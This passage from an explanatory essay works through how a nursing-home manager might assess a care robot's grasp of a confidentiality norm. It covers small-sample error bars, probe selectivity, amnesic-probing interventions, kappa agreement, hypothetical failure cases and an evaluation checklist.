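There is much less evidence about emergencies, with only 20 pairs. If the robot gets 17 of them right, the usual formula for error bars gives a range of 69% to 101%, even though accuracy can't exceed 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against using this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, where it usually understates the uncertainty. A formula better suited to small samples gives 64% to 95%, and the manager would not want a robot that handles emergencies correctly only 64% of the time.

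### The state behind it

The probe's selectivity is 91 − 63 = 28 points. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, a linear probe for parts of speech had a selectivity of 26 points, and a small neural network had only 4.5. The care robot's probe looks like the more selective kind, but the comparison is rough. The robot's probe chooses between two answers, so guessing would score about 50% if the two are equally common, while the other probes chose among 45 parts of speech.

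For the intervention, the engineer removed the state in the scene from each pair where the robot should keep quiet. She predicted that the robot would then answer the visitor, and it did in 71 pairs. When she removed a random direction instead, it answered in 6. In 5 pairs the robot had disclosed the diagnosis before she changed anything, so those pairs could not test her prediction. In the other 24, it kept quiet even without the state. The robot may store the same information in a second place, the engineer may not have removed all of it, or something else may have kept the robot quiet, such as an old filter for unfamiliar faces.

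She also needs to know whether she removed the right thing. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information about parts of speech from the language model BERT, and its accuracy at predicting words fell from 94% to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 90%. When they gave the model the parts of speech separately and retrained part of it, its accuracy recovered fully. The engineer could try a simpler version of this test by removing the state and then telling the robot in words that a visitor can hear and the resident hasn't consented. If it goes quiet again, she probably removed that fact and not its general ability to hold back.

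The assessment still lacks two checks that *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends. One tests *specificity*, which here means checking that removing the state doesn't change how the robot talks about lunch. The other tests *stability*, for example by having the nephew ask the same question in different words.

### Why 80% agreement is weaker than it sounds

A night nurse and a residents' advocate each look at 100 scenes and judge whether the probe's reading matches the scene. Each accepts 70 readings. They both accept 60 and both reject 20, so they agree on 80.

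If each had given out 70 "matches" at random, they would still have agreed on more than half:

pₑ = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

So chance accounts for 58 points of the agreement, and the judges achieved only about half of the agreement possible beyond that. They also agree less on rejected readings, which matter most because the manager needs them to find out where the state goes wrong. The other judge agrees on 60 of the 70 readings that one judge accepts, but on only 20 of the 30 that one rejects.

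The same thing happens in real reviews. *Clinical and healthcare systems-level interventions for postpartum hemorrhage prevention and management*, a review of research from Nigeria, used several pairs of reviewers to decide which articles to include. The pair that screened the most articles agreed on 82% of titles and abstracts (kappa 0.50) and 80% of full texts (kappa 0.56), so kappa was higher for the full texts even though raw agreement was lower.

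The figure of 0.52 is uncertain, since with 100 readings anything from about 0.34 to 0.71 is plausible. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, recommends reporting such a range and notes that not all researchers accept the usual thresholds for good agreement. The correction for chance is also debatable. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that nobody observes chance agreement, so it has to be estimated from a model of how the judges would have labelled things by chance. Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that models chance differently, gives 0.66 for the same judgements. The manager should therefore choose the coefficient in advance, or she may be tempted to pick the one that makes the robot look better.

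The probe matches the engineer's labels in 91% of scenes, but each judge accepts only 70% of its readings. The judges may have seen harder scenes, or the engineer may have labelled as consent some things that a nurse wouldn't, such as a tired shrug. Before anyone changes the robot, the engineer and the two judges should go through the 20 readings that both judges rejected.

### Five verdicts and one claim

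The manager can now apply each standard to the same results.

- *Perceived understanding:* yes. Nine visitors in ten say that the robot understands. But she doesn't know how many would say the same of a robot that only filters out the names of diseases, which would also keep quiet at the bedside.
- *Ability:* yes, narrowly. The robot passed her mark of 80 pairs, though she should be less confident about emergencies.
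- *Verified representation:* in part. The robot has a state that carries information about visitors and consent and guides most of its silences. But the judges' agreement was only moderate, and nobody has looked for a state that represents emergencies, which the norm also involves.
- *Meaning of its own:* open. The probe and the intervention count in favour if the right causal connections are enough for meaning, but they don't help if Searle is right.
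- *Experience:* unknown. A robot that feels something and one that feels nothing could both produce every number in the table.

The strongest claim she can defend is this:

With its current software and access to this home's consent records, the robot usually follows the home's norm about mentioning diagnoses in front of visitors. In most of the tested scenes where it should keep quiet, it does so because an internal state registers that a visitor can hear and that the resident hasn't consented.

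On the functional account, this is a partial understanding of the norm. The claim doesn't cover the aunt's will, another home or the robot after its next software update.

The assessment also doesn't settle whether to install the robot. The robot disclosed the diagnosis in 5 of the 100 scenes where it should have kept quiet. Those scenes were probably harder than an ordinary visit, but the manager may still decide to let the robot carry the tablets and have a nurse answer questions about them.

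### Changing one result at a time

The table below compares the verdicts if one result changes and the others stay as they were.

| Standard | Original results | No effect of the intervention | Right state, poor conduct | Failure in emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability | Yes, narrowly | Yes, narrowly | No | Only without an emergency |
| Verified representation | In part | No evidence of use | In part, but easily overridden | In part, without the exception |
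| Meaning of its own | Open | Open, with less in favour | Open | Open |
| Experience | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

*No effect of the intervention.* Suppose removing the state makes the robot answer in only 7 pairs instead of 71, about the same as the 6 for the random direction. The probe still reads the state just as well, but the manager no longer has evidence that the robot uses it. Elazar and colleagues found something similar with BERT. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the most common answer, yet the model predicted words just as well after they removed this information. Across the six properties they studied, the probe's accuracy had no clear relation to how much the model depended on the property.

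The engineer should keep looking for the state after one failure, though. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) tested the removal method that Elazar and colleagues had used. In two of three cases, removing random directions affected the model more than removing the target information did. This didn't happen with mean projection or LEACE, which are more precise, so the engineer should repeat the experiment with one of them and look for a second copy of the information. Until the engineer finds something, the manager has to drop the second sentence of her claim. The manager can still say that the robot usually follows the norm, but she has less reason to expect this in scenes unlike the ones she tested.

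A robot can have the right representation and still behave poorly. Suppose the visitors in the behavioural test ask three times instead of once, and the robot often gives in. It now gets 127 scenes right and only 33 full pairs. The inspection results stay the same because they come from scenes where the visitor asked once. The robot still registers that the aunt hasn't consented, and this still guides its first reply, but a persistent visitor can override it.

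The robot fails the ability standard. By the functional standard it keeps some understanding of the norm, but the manager can't say that this understanding reliably guides what it tells visitors. A manager who had read only the inspection results might have installed the robot. Those results are still useful to the makers, who should look for whatever overrides the state before they try to teach the robot the norm again. Visitors who got what they wanted may continue to say that the robot understands.

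*Failure in emergencies.* Suppose the totals stay at 184 scenes and 86 pairs, but 13 of the 14 failed pairs involve emergencies. The robot gets 79 of the other 80 pairs right but only 7 of the 20 emergency pairs. In 11 of those 20, it says nothing about the diagnosis while the resident is unconscious.

The figures in the first table haven't changed, and from that table alone the manager would reach the same verdict as before. But she now has to limit her claim to visits when nobody needs urgent help. That claim is accurate but hard to act on, because she can't ensure that emergencies happen only when the robot is elsewhere. She could have the robot call a nurse whenever someone seems unwell, but then the system she is judging would include the nurse, and she would have to test the two together.

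### A short checklist

1. Name the system, the target and the setting, including the software version and the records the robot can use.
2. Choose the standard, the pass mark and the agreement coefficient before seeing any results.
3. Score pairs as well as scenes, and report them separately for each fact and each kind of mistake.
4. Find a comparison for every figure, such as a control probe, a random direction or visitors' opinions of a simpler robot.
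5. Look for a state for every part of the norm, including its exceptions.
6. Check that changing a state alters the right behaviour, leaves other behaviour alone and has the same effect when the question is reworded.
7. Have people from outside the engineering team judge the readings, and report kappa with its range.
8. Claim no more than the tests covered, and repeat them after every software update.
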